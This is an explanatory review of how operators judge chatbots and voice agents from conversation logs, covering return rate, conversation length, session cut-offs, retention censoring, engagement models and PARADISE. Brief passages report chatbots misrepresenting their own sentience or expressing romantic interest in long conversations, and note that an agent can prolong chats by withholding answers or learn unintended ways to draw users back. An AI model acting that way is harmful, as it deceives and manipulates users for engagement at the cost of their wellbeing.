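# Judging conversational agents from their logs: return rate, conversation length and user frustration

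## What conversation logs record and how the measures are computed

A conversational agent is a program that talks with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice, such as a phone line that gives out bus times, a voice assistant like Alexa, or a chatbot like ChatGPT. Operators usually keep a conversation log, a record of messages, times, user identifiers and actions such as closing the chat or asking for a different reply. They use these logs to judge how good the agent is. The logs are inexpensive to collect because users create them by using the product, without filling in a survey. Operators look mostly at whether people come back, how long they stay, and whether they give up or get annoyed. Each of these is an implicit signal, meaning behaviour that an analyst treats as evidence of the agent's quality although the user did not intend it as a judgement. Each is also a proxy, a quantity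 measured in place of the one that matters, which here is how good the agent is.

In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) argued that dialog researchers cared too much about how human an agent seemed and too little about whether it had helped anyone. They wrote that logfile analysis can determine whether a user returns to the agent, how often, and how long the user stays. They also had a test for single turns (a turn is one user message and the agent's reply to it). Their chatbot Qubot was meant to keep a conversation going when no other agent could answer, and they judged it by whether the conversation then continued smoothly or the user quit or got frustrated. The proposal takes up two sentences before the paper moves on to other methods, including a study that uses the user's next message as feedback.

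### Real users and paid ones

The proposal only makes sense if the people in the log want something. Eskenazi and colleagues define a real user as someone with a personal need for what the agent offers, whether that is a completed task, fun or company. A paid tester earns the same money whether or not the agent gets the answer right. The paper illustrates the difference with a dialog from a public set of restaurant searches. A paid tester asks for Eritrean food in the south of town, the system asks for confirmation that any kind of food will do, and the tester says yes. In a second version, the user objects, repeats the request and explains that Eritrean food is like Ethiopian or Somali food. Eskenazi and colleagues wrote that objection themselves, so the example illustrates their argument but isn't evidence for it. It still shows why such mistakes are hard to find in logs, since the paid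 tester's dialog continues without a complaint or any other sign from the tester that something went wrong.

In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) studied calls to Let's Go, a phone system that gave out Pittsburgh bus times when the transit authority's staff were off duty. They compared 102 dialogs from 39 recruited subjects with 200 calls from the general public. The recruits' dialogs were longer, and 80.7% of them succeeded, against 67% for the public, who interrupted more and asked for help more often. Both groups used the same agent, but the recruits had a quiet room, a landline and set tasks, while a member of the public might be calling from the street. A dialog counted as a success if the system collected enough information to query its database and read out the result, even if the timetable was for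 the wrong stop.

Conversation length depends partly on whether and how users are paid. Eskenazi and colleagues expect paid users to drop their goal when pursuing it would mean a longer dialog, but Ai and colleagues found paid recruits more patient than real callers. The papers probably differ because crowdworkers earn by the task and want to finish quickly, whereas the Pittsburgh recruits were paid for their time.

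Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2016) argued in *DialPort* that no single research group could find enough real users and keep them interested, so they built a web portal to which any group could connect its system. By 2019 the portal offered restaurant search from Cambridge and chatbots from California, among other things, and a daily report counted second, third and later visits. DialPort recognised returning visitors by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If a crowdworker came back without pay, DialPort counted them as a real user from then on.

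A later version of DialPort recruited users through Facebook adverts. According to Huynh, Mehri and colleagues (2022), in *The DialPort tools*, $2,500 of advertising brought in more than 4,000 dialogs, of which 2,960 had at least four turns. Some visitors left after a turn or two, and the team counted only those who stayed for a substantial conversation as real users. This is a reasonable way to discard idle clicks, but it also discards people who tried a bad agent and left, and a measure of quitting needs to include them.

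### What is in a log and what is missing

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, shows what raw logs contain. The team offered free access to OpenAI's models through the hosting site Hugging Face in return for consent to publish the chats. Each record holds the text, the times, the country and state, some browser details and a hashed IP address (a code that hides the address but stays the same whenever the address does). Users had no accounts, and the server stored about 2.7 million separate turns, so the team had to reconstruct conversations by matching earlier text, addresses and browser details. They had to loosen the address rule because some users' addresses changed partway through a chat.

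Conversation logs don't record the user's goal, and readers who try to infer it get mixed results. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had two people judge whether the agent had completed the user's main task. The two agreed on 62% of the sample, a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hicke and Tomlinson also looked at WildChat conversations that a language model had labelled incomplete and found that many contained no definite task, with the user typing only "Hi".

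Logs also don't record what happens after the conversation. The bus information line's log ends when the caller hangs up, so it doesn't show whether the caller caught the bus. Similarly, a chat log doesn't show whether the agent's code ran the next morning or whether its advice turned out to be sound.

Logs also differ in how they identify users. Microsoft recognises users of its Bing Copilot chatbot by logins and cookies, which works fairly well. When a log has only IP addresses, one person with a phone and a laptop looks like two people who each came once, and an office sharing one connection looks like a single user who returns often. Hicke and Tomlinson tried to clean WildChat's later release by removing addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses, under 0.2% of the total, but 677,000 conversations,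 about a fifth of the total. Any figure for conversations per user in the uncleaned data would therefore depend heavily on a few thousand addresses that are probably not individual people.

A log also doesn't record why a user stopped appearing in it. WildChat's GPT-4 service had no traffic from July to October 2023 because the team had suspended it to save money, so a GPT-4 user who disappears from the data during those months had not necessarily lost interest.

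### The formulas

The usual measures are fractions and averages. A session here means a run of turns by one user with no gap longer than a chosen cut-off.

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Mean conversation length | total turns ÷ number of sessions |
| Median conversation length | the middle value when sessions stand in order of length |
| Return rate | new users who come back within N days ÷ all new users |
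| Day-N retention | new users active on the Nth day after their first conversation ÷ all new users |
| Daily-to-monthly ratio | average number of users active per day ÷ number active at least once that month |
| Time between sessions | start of the next session − end of the previous one |
| Regeneration rate | replies for which the user requested a new version at least once ÷ all replies |
| Abandonment rate | sessions that stop with no sign that the user reached the goal ÷ all sessions |

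Most of the difficulty lies in details that the fractions hide.

WildChat conversations have a mean length of about 2.5 turns, but 59% consist of a single turn, so the median is one. Conversation lengths on companion apps have a far longer tail. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, counted 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022 on Chai, an app where people chat with invented characters. Half had ten messages or fewer (one turn is two messages), while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. In the tail, the share of conversations with n messages fell roughly as n^−1.8. A distribution with that exponent has an infinite mean, because the sum of n × n^−1.8 grows without limit, so the sample average depends on which enormous conversations happen to be included. Irvine and colleagues note that the variance is undefined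 and conclude from this that the sample mean will not converge, but the infinite mean is the more basic problem.

Their remedy was to average only conversations of at most 100 messages. This works, but it can lower the average for a better agent. Suppose three conversations have 20, 40 and 90 messages, for a mean of 50. If a better agent extends the third to 110 messages, that conversation is excluded and the mean falls to 30. The Chai data also have a spike at 70 messages, which was the daily limit for users who did not pay, so some conversations that users seem to have chosen to end stopped because of the limit.

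Analysts commonly measure a conversation's length in minutes by subtracting the first timestamp from the last, as *Access Patterns for Robots and Humans in Web Archives* (2013) does for web visits. If the timestamps are those of the user's messages, a one-turn conversation is recorded as lasting zero minutes, however long the user spent reading the reply. Most WildChat conversations have only one turn, so their measured length would be zero.

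Day-N retention and the return rate can disagree. Someone who comes back on days 6 and 8 but not on day 7 has returned within a week but doesn't count toward day-7 retention. The denominator matters too. Irvine and colleagues divide by users, while *Unveiling the Impact of Multi-Modal Interactions on User Engagement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which studied next-day retention on a role-play platform with 146,179 users, averages over conversations. If one person has nine conversations on the first day and returns the next, and another has one and does not return, retention is 50% averaged over users but 90% averaged over conversations. Averaging over conversations gives heavy users more weight. The platform also gave out daily login rewards, so part of its next-day retention may reflect the rewards rather than the chat.

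The daily-to-monthly ratio is the average share of days on which a monthly user turns up. With 1,000 monthly users and 200 on a typical day, the ratio is 0.2, or six days in thirty. Very different products can have this same ratio. One might have 1,000 users who each come on six days, and another might have roughly 170 who come every day and 830 who come once.

Regeneration is the most specific of the signals because it applies to a single reply. It requires a button, which a voice assistant does not have. Users can rephrase the question instead, which the log records as an ordinary new turn.

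Abandonment is the least settled measure because someone has to decide what counts as a sign of success, which might be a thank-you or a finished booking. Firms that sell customer-service agents often look for signs of failure instead. Zendesk treats any conversation that does not escalate to a human as "deflected", including those that end with the agent's default reply. The makers of Fin, a support agent, record an "assumed resolution" when the customer neither asked for the human team nor typed a negative response. If 20 customers in 100 support chats ask for a person, 30 confirm that the answer helped, and 50 just stop, the abandonment rate is 50% and the deflection rate is 80%. Zendesk also offers a stricter count, which requires, among other things, that the agent understood the customer's last message.

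Some dashboards come with an interpretation of their measures. Microsoft, for example, advises that higher values for conversation time and turns generally suggest that users find the agent helpful or engaging. The way these measures are calculated gives no more support to that interpretation than to the opposite one, that users find the agent unhelpful or unengaging.

### Where a session ends

Almost every figure above depends on where one session ends and the next begins. Suppose a user writes at 9:00, 9:05, 9:50 and 9:55, and the agent answers each time. The gaps are 5, 45 and 5 minutes. If a gap of more than 30 minutes starts a new session, there are two sessions of two turns each, and the user has returned once. With a 60-minute cut-off, there is one session of four turns and no return. A longer cut-off can only merge sessions, so it raises mean length and lowers the number of returns.

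Day-N retention avoids this problem because it counts calendar days, but the midnight boundary creates a smaller, similar one. A new user who writes at 23:50 and again at 00:10 counts as retained on day 1.

The common cut-off between sessions is 30 minutes, though its origin gives little reason to trust it. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces it to a 1995 study of web browsing by Catledge and Pitkow. They found a mean gap of 9.3 minutes between actions and added one and a half standard deviations to get 25.5 minutes, which later writers rounded up to 30. Halfaker and colleagues propose finding the cut-off in the data instead. They plot the gaps between a user's actions on a logarithmic scale, where two humps usually appear, one around a minute and one around a day. They then fit a bell curve to each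 hump and put the cut-off where a gap is equally likely to belong to either. Across their datasets, the cut-off ranged from 14 minutes for games of *League of Legends* to 335 minutes for questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, with 115 minutes for web searches. They recommend about an hour as a rule of thumb.

*What's in a Session* (2010), by contrast, found no natural break in the gaps between individual users' web requests, and every session statistic it examined shifted steadily with the timeout. Neither study covered chatbots. This one counted raw web requests and the other counted deliberate actions such as searches and edits, which may explain part of the disagreement.

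The limited evidence on chatbots suggests that the choice of cut-off matters there too. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT users took about 26 minutes (1,580 seconds) on average to write their next message, even after the most extreme values were removed. On Grok, xAI's chatbot, the average was about 16 minutes (931 seconds). Long pauses raise these means, and the typical pause is surely much shorter. Still, people evidently leave a chat open and return to it later, so a single conversation on screen may contain several sessions. Companies also use different cut-offs. Social Media Today (2026) reported in July that Meta's new measures for its business chatbots count a conversation as new only after 24 hours of inactivity. Meta's "average conversation length" is therefore not comparable with one based on a 30-minute cut-off. It is therefore sensible to compute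 a result at several cut-offs and check whether it holds.

### Users who have not come back yet

When a log ends, the analyst cannot tell whether a user who has not returned will come back later or has gone for good. Statisticians call this censoring. It affects recent users most, because they have had the least time to return.

Suppose a log ends on 30 June. A hundred people start using an agent on 1 June, of whom 15 return within two days and another 25 within the week. Another hundred start on 28 June, and 25 of them return in the remaining two days. Dividing all returns by all users gives 65 out of 200, or 32.5%. That understates the seven-day return rate, because the log covers only two days for half the users. The simplest fix is to count only the first group, which gives 40%, but this discards the second group's data and delays the result. Irvine and colleagues point out that a day-30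 figure takes at least 30 days to collect, during which users must keep talking to the same chatbot.

A second correction is the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, which uses each person's data for as long as the log covers them. In the first two days, 40 of 200 people returned, so 80% had not. Of the 85 people in the early group who were still away after two days, 60 (70.6%) stayed away for the rest of the week. Multiplying 80% by 70.6% gives 56.5% who did not return within seven days, so the estimated return rate is 43.5%. This method assumes that late arrivals would go on to behave as early ones did. That is doubtful for chatbots, because Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who joined Bing Copilot later in 2024 used it quite differently from those who joined earlier.

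Average time between sessions is calculated only from users who came back, so it is biased towards those who returned quickly.

Measuring retention requires knowing each user's first conversation, which the Copilot data did not label. Hicke and Tomlinson treated users as new if they had not appeared in the preceding three months. Under this rule, someone who tried Copilot in 2023, gave up and came back in May 2024 would count as new.

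### Who holds the logs

The companies that run conversational agents hold nearly all of the conversation logs. Zhao and colleagues complained in 2016 that industry viewed its data and pools of users as "strategic competitive resources". Eskenazi and colleagues added that even Amazon's university chatbot contest gave each team only its own conversations. They concluded that outsiders have no way to replicate company findings. Privacy is also an obstacle to sharing logs, since people tell chatbots things they would not want published.

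The public collections of logs all have gaps for computing these measures. The Let's Go bus calls are available in full, with over 170,000 dialogs from 11 years of service. Irvine and colleagues released 50 million partial Chai conversations. The annotations they list cover regeneration, star ratings and the number of later messages, but not retention. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models from a demonstration site, but Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found its metadata too limited for following users and chose WildChat instead.

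For ShareChat, Yan and colleagues gathered 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links. The conversations average 4.62 turns, with a median of two. People presumably share chats that went well or were at least interesting, so the collection is poorly suited to studying quitting. It has user counts only for Perplexity and times for each turn only for ChatGPT and Grok, so it can't be used to compute a general return rate. It is also hard to combine with WildChat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses recent releases of both, cautions that any contrast between them mixes differences in data collection, model versions and geography.

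WildChat remains the best public source for following users over time, but its sample is unusual. Mean conversation length fell from about 2.5 turns in the first release to 1.6 in the later one. Hicke and Tomlinson found large spikes of templated prompts in the later data, mostly repeated translation or labelling requests that look more like software than conversation, so they dropped everything from September 2024 on. The remaining data still resembled that of the heaviest Copilot users more than that of ordinary ones.

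Hicke and Tomlinson's study also comes about as close as any to checking a company log against a public one. Over six months of 2024, the number of user messages per conversation rose by about half in Copilot and fell slightly in WildChat. They could not release the Copilot data, and they chart the rise only relative to the first day. However, the totals they give for their daily samples work out to an average of about 4.6 messages per conversation over the six months, counting both the user's and the agent's messages. The two trends may differ because of differences in the users, the products or the way each log identifies a person, but people outside Microsoft cannot find out which.

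## Why the same behaviour can mean a good agent or a bad one

Even if Microsoft published its whole Copilot log and anyone could confirm that conversations grew by about half over those six months of 2024, we still wouldn't know whether Copilot had improved. People might have been giving it bigger jobs, enjoying it more, or needing more attempts to get a usable answer. Judging an agent from its logs therefore requires a theory of why users behaved as they did.

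### The case for trusting behaviour

The simplest theory is revealed preference, the economists' idea that people's choices show what they want. Users give something up when they make a choice. Someone who asks a fourth question spends time they could have used for something else, whereas leaving a five-star or one-star rating takes almost no effort. Users also know what they came for, while outside readers have to guess, and Hicke and Tomlinson's two readers often guessed differently.

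Logs also cover every kind of use, including requests that no test designer would have thought of, and they include people who never answer surveys. Unlike paid testers, ordinary users are not performing for anyone. Logs also provide more data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that surveys typically produce orders of magnitude less data than platforms collect by observation.

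In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It doesn't treat time spent as a measure of success, and says that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked".

Behavioural measures in general warrant some caution. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, compared the model people said they preferred with the one their behaviour favoured, judged by which model they spoke to first and how much they wrote. The two matched only about 30–39% of the time, when random choice among the four models would give 25%.

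### Why conversations get long

It helps to split conversation length into three parts:

conversation length = turns the task needs + turns spent repairing errors + turns continued for pleasure

Suppose booking a table takes four turns. A good booking agent finishes in four, but one that keeps mishearing the date might need five more turns to correct it, for a total of nine. A companion chatbot might also reach nine turns, with one spent answering a question and eight on a chat the user enjoys. The last two conversations look identical on a dashboard that shows only the number of turns.

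Measuring repairs separately is an old idea. *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System* proposed counting the correction turns taken by the system and the user, and also measuring "implicit recovery", the percentage of misunderstood sentences that the system put right from context. In its example, the speech recogniser inserted words that looked like a question about the ticket price. The system ignored them because price was irrelevant at that point, and asked the user to confirm only the details it had understood correctly. Counting correction turns alone would not capture this recovery.

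In the WildChat and Bing Chat logs, users spent nearly a quarter of their turns trying to get across something they had already said. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) used a language model to label the turns, and classed 18% as repairs and another 5% as reformulations of an earlier request. In MultiWOZ, a set of booking dialogs between people, the figures were 3% and 4%. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the people in MultiWOZ were paid crowdworkers with set tasks.

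A product can look more successful when its users have to retry more often. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some users of Microsoft's Bing search engine very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked better next to the poor results.

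How many turns an agent should take depends on its purpose. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), which describes Microsoft's social chatbot XiaoIce, gives an expected number of turns per session for each type of system:

| System | Expected turns per session |
|---|---|
| Web search | 1 |
| Personal assistant | 1–3 |
| Task completion, such as travel planning | 3–7 |
| Social chatbot | 10 or more |

By this standard, a ten-turn session is too long for a booking agent but barely long enough for a social chatbot. The paper measures a social chatbot's success by turns per session, because it says these chatbots exist to meet a need for affection and belonging. But sessions with the same number of turns can please one user and annoy another. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks XiaoIce for the time. The chatbot knows the answer but chats about something else first, gives the time at the end,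 and then asks whether the user is planning a trip. A user who wanted to talk would enjoy this, but one with a train to catch would be annoyed.

Even a conversation that people choose to continue may be bad for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied heavy users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. These are correlations, so the messages may not have caused the extra length. But an operator who treated length as a sign of quality would have counted those conversations among the best.

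### Why users come back

Return also has more than one cause. A user needs a reason to use an agent of this kind, and must then choose this one over the alternatives:

chance of return = chance that a need arises × chance that the user then picks this agent

Return rate depends on the share of users who have a need and the share of those who bring it back to the agent. Suppose that in a given month 30% of a tax helper's users have a tax question and 90% of those bring it back to the helper. Its return rate is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Suppose also that 90% of a daily assistant's users have a question but only half of those choose the assistant. Its return rate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The assistant's return rate is much higher, even though users with a need are far more likely to choose the tax helper. The log can't separate the two factors, because it doesn't record the questions that people took elsewhere.

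The chance that someone picks an agent depends partly on its price, what else is available, and whether an employer has paid for a licence, so it isn't a pure measure of quality either.

Comparing two versions of the same agent avoids much of this. If the operator assigns users to versions at random, both groups should have about the same needs. Suppose the new tax helper has a return rate of 0.24 and the old one had 0.27. If the rate of need is 0.3 in both groups, the share of users with a need who pick the helper has fallen from 90% to 80%. This assumes that the agent doesn't change how often needs arise, but it may. Users of a good programming tutor need less help as they learn. Bad tax advice can lead to a letter from the tax office, which gives the user a new question for the helper.

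Kohavi and colleagues used a similar decomposition to decide what Bing should measure. They wrote monthly queries as users × sessions per user × queries per session. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, which leaves the other two terms. They wanted queries per session to fall, provided people still completed their tasks, since a fall can also mean people gave up. They wanted sessions per user to rise, because "satisfied users will come more". They would have preferred to count tasks instead of sessions, but sessions were easier to identify.

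Microsoft still uses sessions per user as a reference. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared it with a new measure of search success, trained on human judgements of whole sessions. In 12 live experiments where sessions per user had moved significantly, the new measure moved in the same direction in seven, in the opposite direction in one, and not significantly in four. They acknowledge that such agreement doesn't prove that either measure captures satisfaction. Across roughly 4,000 experiments, the new measure detected a difference about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did, so return is a fairly insensitive measure even with Bing's traffic.

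### When people choose what they don't want

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that it is often a mistake to assume users' choices show what they want, as the decompositions so far do. They describe a guest at a party who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right, even though the host would see the same behaviour.

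The model gives each user an impulsive self ("system 1") and a reflective self ("system 2"), and treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self while it is still interested, and consuming the item means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q (the content's "span"), and the impulsive self wants one more with probability p (the content's "moreishness"). If the impulsive self wants one more, the user continues automatically, even if the reflective self has had enough.

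A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1−q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second, the user stays only because of impulse, for p/(1−p) items on average, and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives:

expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the expected value is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all, and the session length is zero.

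Set W to 1 and start with v = 3, q = 0.5 and no moreishness. Here are three ways to double the length of a session:

| Change | v | q | p | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More to be interested in | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Same job, done slowly | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell these changes apart, although the first doubles the value to the user and the last removes three quarters of it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions isn't the most valuable content, it is either more moreish than the most valuable content or has a longer span and a lower value per item. Their example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A chatbot that spreads its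 answer over four turns has the same effect, even if it isn't moreish.

The model also predicts that users may leave suddenly. If the platform keeps raising p from the starting point, it sees only steady growth in session length until p reaches 0.8, where sessions average six items and their value to the user is exactly zero. Any further increase makes using the app worse than not using it, so the user quits "cold turkey".

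Some moreishness can be good for users, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 added to p, the user is best off with p at about 0.29 and sessions of about 2.4 items. Session length peaks at a much higher p, at about 7.7 items, where the value to the user is zero again.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that session length is a good proxy for benefit to users when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Maximising engagement then gives users nearly the best result available. An operator comparing a new chatbot model with an old one usually can't assume equal value, because it is trying to find out whether the new model's replies are worth more.

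They built the model for content feeds and assumed that items are independent, the user's tastes don't change, and the reflective self accurately predicts what a visit will be worth. Chatbot users also have to type something to continue, unlike people watching a feed that plays automatically. In an extension of the model, having to choose the next item interrupts the impulsive self, so chatbots may be less moreish than feeds. But previews of the next item can reactivate the impulsive self, and a chatbot's offer to say more might do the same.

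### Inferring value from return

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many people use the platform as well as how long they stay. If sessions get longer while fewer people use the platform, the content is probably moreish and of little value. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build a method on this idea. They infer value from when users return and disregard how long they stay, because opening an app tends to be a more deliberate decision than watching one more video.

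They model visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. There is a constant base rate of visits, and each past session adds two terms to it:

added rate after time t = a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

The first term is the impulsive pull of the session and the second is the effect of its usefulness. Each a is the average number of further visits the session directly triggers through that effect, and each b is how fast the effect fades. The key assumption is that b₁ is larger than b₂, so the impulsive pull fades faster than the effect of usefulness.

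In most of the paper's simulations, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. If time is measured in days and a₁ and a₂ are both 0.25, impulse adds 1 visit per day to the rate right after a session, and usefulness adds 0.25. Usefulness overtakes impulse after about 11 hours. A day after the session, it adds 0.092 visits per day and impulse adds 0.018. The method compares sessions with different content to estimate which kinds of item have the lasting effect for a given user, and then recommends more of them.

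In this example, the two routes each trigger a quarter of a visit and differ only in timing, so a 30-day return rate would count them equally. The paper therefore supports a model of when people return, which is much more detailed than the return rate on a typical dashboard.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if they fade at different rates and if, among other conditions, the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Chatbot use would often break that last condition, because people who come back the next morning tend to continue yesterday's task. They tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model itself. One test used over a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a real person about 280 years at ten sessions a day. They suggest pooling data from similar users, but nobody has shown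 that the method works on real users.

### Habit and dependence

Measuring return avoids the problem of impulse only if the impulse fades quickly. Agarwal and colleagues find that their estimates of what the user values become very inaccurate when the effects of impulse and usefulness fade at the same rate. The result should be worse if a habit outlasts the usefulness of the sessions that formed it. Because the method treats whichever effect lasts longer as usefulness, it would count the habit as value and recommend more of whatever reinforces it.

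The paper doesn't model long-term addictive behaviour, and acknowledges that users may keep returning even if the platform isn't meeting their long-term goals. It cites evidence that value and retention usually go together, and expects return to be generally more informative than engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues also exclude addiction, and in their model the reflective self alone decides whether to visit. But losing control over that decision is a large part of dependence.

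Some chatbot users describe their own use this way. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, dependent participants reported using chatbots more often, and in many contexts whether or not a chatbot was appropriate. Dependence raises both factors in the earlier formula, since more situations feel like a need and the user rarely considers an alternative. If both reach 0.95, the return rate is 0.90, twice that of the daily assistant.

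People who frequently return to a chatbot aren't necessarily dependent on it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) stresses that heavy use may remain purposeful and controlled, and that the signs of a problem are impaired control and disruption to the rest of life. A log doesn't directly show either sign. A programmer who opens a chatbot 40 times a day for work could have the same visit times as someone who has tried to stop and can't.

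Return may also be related to what happens within sessions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people on a content platform came back sooner after longer sessions. With sessions divided at 20 minutes, the median difference in return time was about 2.7 hours. The paper describes this result as observational, and it may only mean that keen users both stay longer and return sooner. But if whatever prolongs a session also brings people back, OpenAI's two measures are less separate than its policy implies.

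Kleinberg and colleagues suggest interrupting people as a more direct test. A suggested break gives users a chance to reflect on whether to stay, so if many leave as soon as one appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. OpenAI began showing break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. The example it published has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which lets users report that they regret the time they spent. The log could still show how many people leave after a reminder.

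### Goodhart's law

Operators try to raise these measures as well as read them, and a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

The crisps-and-salad model shows how this happens. Suppose an operator's past versions differed mainly in how much they offered to interest the user. Longer sessions then went with happier users, so the operator has good evidence for using length as a proxy. It then tests many new versions and keeps whichever has the longest sessions. Sooner or later one of them is more moreish. With p at 0.79 and everything else as at the starting point, sessions average 5.8 items, which is longer than in any row of the table, but the version's value to the user is only 0.24. The old correlation held among versions that nobody had selected for length, and selecting for length favoured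 a kind of version that the old data didn't contain.

Kohavi and colleagues warn against choosing any criterion that a team can easily improve by doing something clearly wrong. If Bing's engineers had made query counts their goal, they would have had a reason to keep the bug. Conversation length has the same weakness, because an agent can lengthen a conversation by holding back the answer.

Return rate is harder to inflate because the user has to choose to come back, but notifications and daily login rewards can increase it without improving the agent's replies. Agarwal and colleagues similarly warn that a platform could maximise daily active users by making every session so gripping that people come back on impulse alone.

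How much a proxy weakens depends on how hard the operator tries to improve it and on what the operator can change. Fixing a slow server is unlikely to make the return rate misleading. Training the agent to increase returns is riskier, because the agent can learn unintended ways of bringing people back. A return rate that nobody has tried to raise is therefore better evidence of quality than the same rate after a year of choosing versions of the agent that raise it.

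## Log measures compared with users' own ratings

Researchers can test whether a log measure, such as conversation length, reflects user satisfaction by asking users to rate their conversations. They then check, across many conversations, whether the measure rises and falls with each conversation's rating. If it does, an operator can estimate satisfaction from logs instead of surveys, at least for similar agents and users.

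Most of these studies report a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so an r of 0.8 means 64% and an r of 0.1 means 1%.

### PARADISE

In the 1990s, two Italian researchers compared a pair of telephone agents that gave out train times. The first agent stopped to confirm the cities with a yes-or-no question. It succeeded more often than the second, but its dialogues were about twice as long. The comparison couldn't show which agent was better, because nobody knew how much success was worth in extra turns. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed working this out from users' satisfaction. Their formula is:

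performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …]

Here κ measures task success. It is the same kappa that measures agreement between human readers, but it compares the details the agent and user settled on (the cities, the time of day, the train) with the details in the user's assigned task:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. An agent that gets 79.5% right when chance would give 7.9% has a κ of 0.777. Each c is a measure that counts against the agent, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on repairs. N converts each quantity into standard deviations above or below its average, which puts seconds, utterances and success on one scale.

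The weights α and w come from an experiment in which users carry out set tasks with the agent and fill in a satisfaction survey after each one. A multiple linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the survey scores. The analyst drops any factor that makes no significant difference and refits the weights.

The paper demonstrates this on 16 invented dialogues. In those figures the number of utterances has a correlation of −0.91 with satisfaction, so length looks like an excellent (negative) measure of quality. The regression drops it anyway. The long dialogues are the ones with many repairs, and once the formula includes repairs, length adds nothing significant. What remains is:

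performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

By this formula, the quicker agent does better than the careful one, although the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The data are invented, so the example is not evidence about real callers, but it shows that conversation length can track satisfaction closely when something else is annoying users.

Once analysts have the weights, they can use the formula to score new dialogues without more surveys. Walker, Litman and colleagues warned that the weights might not carry over to other agents or tasks, and later tests supported the warning. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes an application to three real systems, for email, voice dialling and train times. The formula predicted satisfaction much better for the train system than for the voice dialler, and it couldn't distinguish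 between groups of users. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

PARADISE subtracts conversation length from the agent's score because its users wanted a train time and every extra turn delayed it. The regression could in principle give length a negative weight, so that longer conversations would raise the score. This might happen with an agent that people talk to for fun.

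### Ratings and length in the Alexa Prize

The Alexa Prize, a competition that Amazon launched in 2017, provided a large test of this. University teams built "socialbots", chatbots for casual conversation about topics such as films, sport and music. Anyone with an Alexa device could say "let's chat", and Amazon connected them to one of the bots at random. At the end, Alexa asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with that bot again. The grand prize required conversations of 20 minutes with an average rating of 4, so Amazon treated length as a goal in itself. These bots predate today's language models and relied heavily on scripts and retrieved facts.

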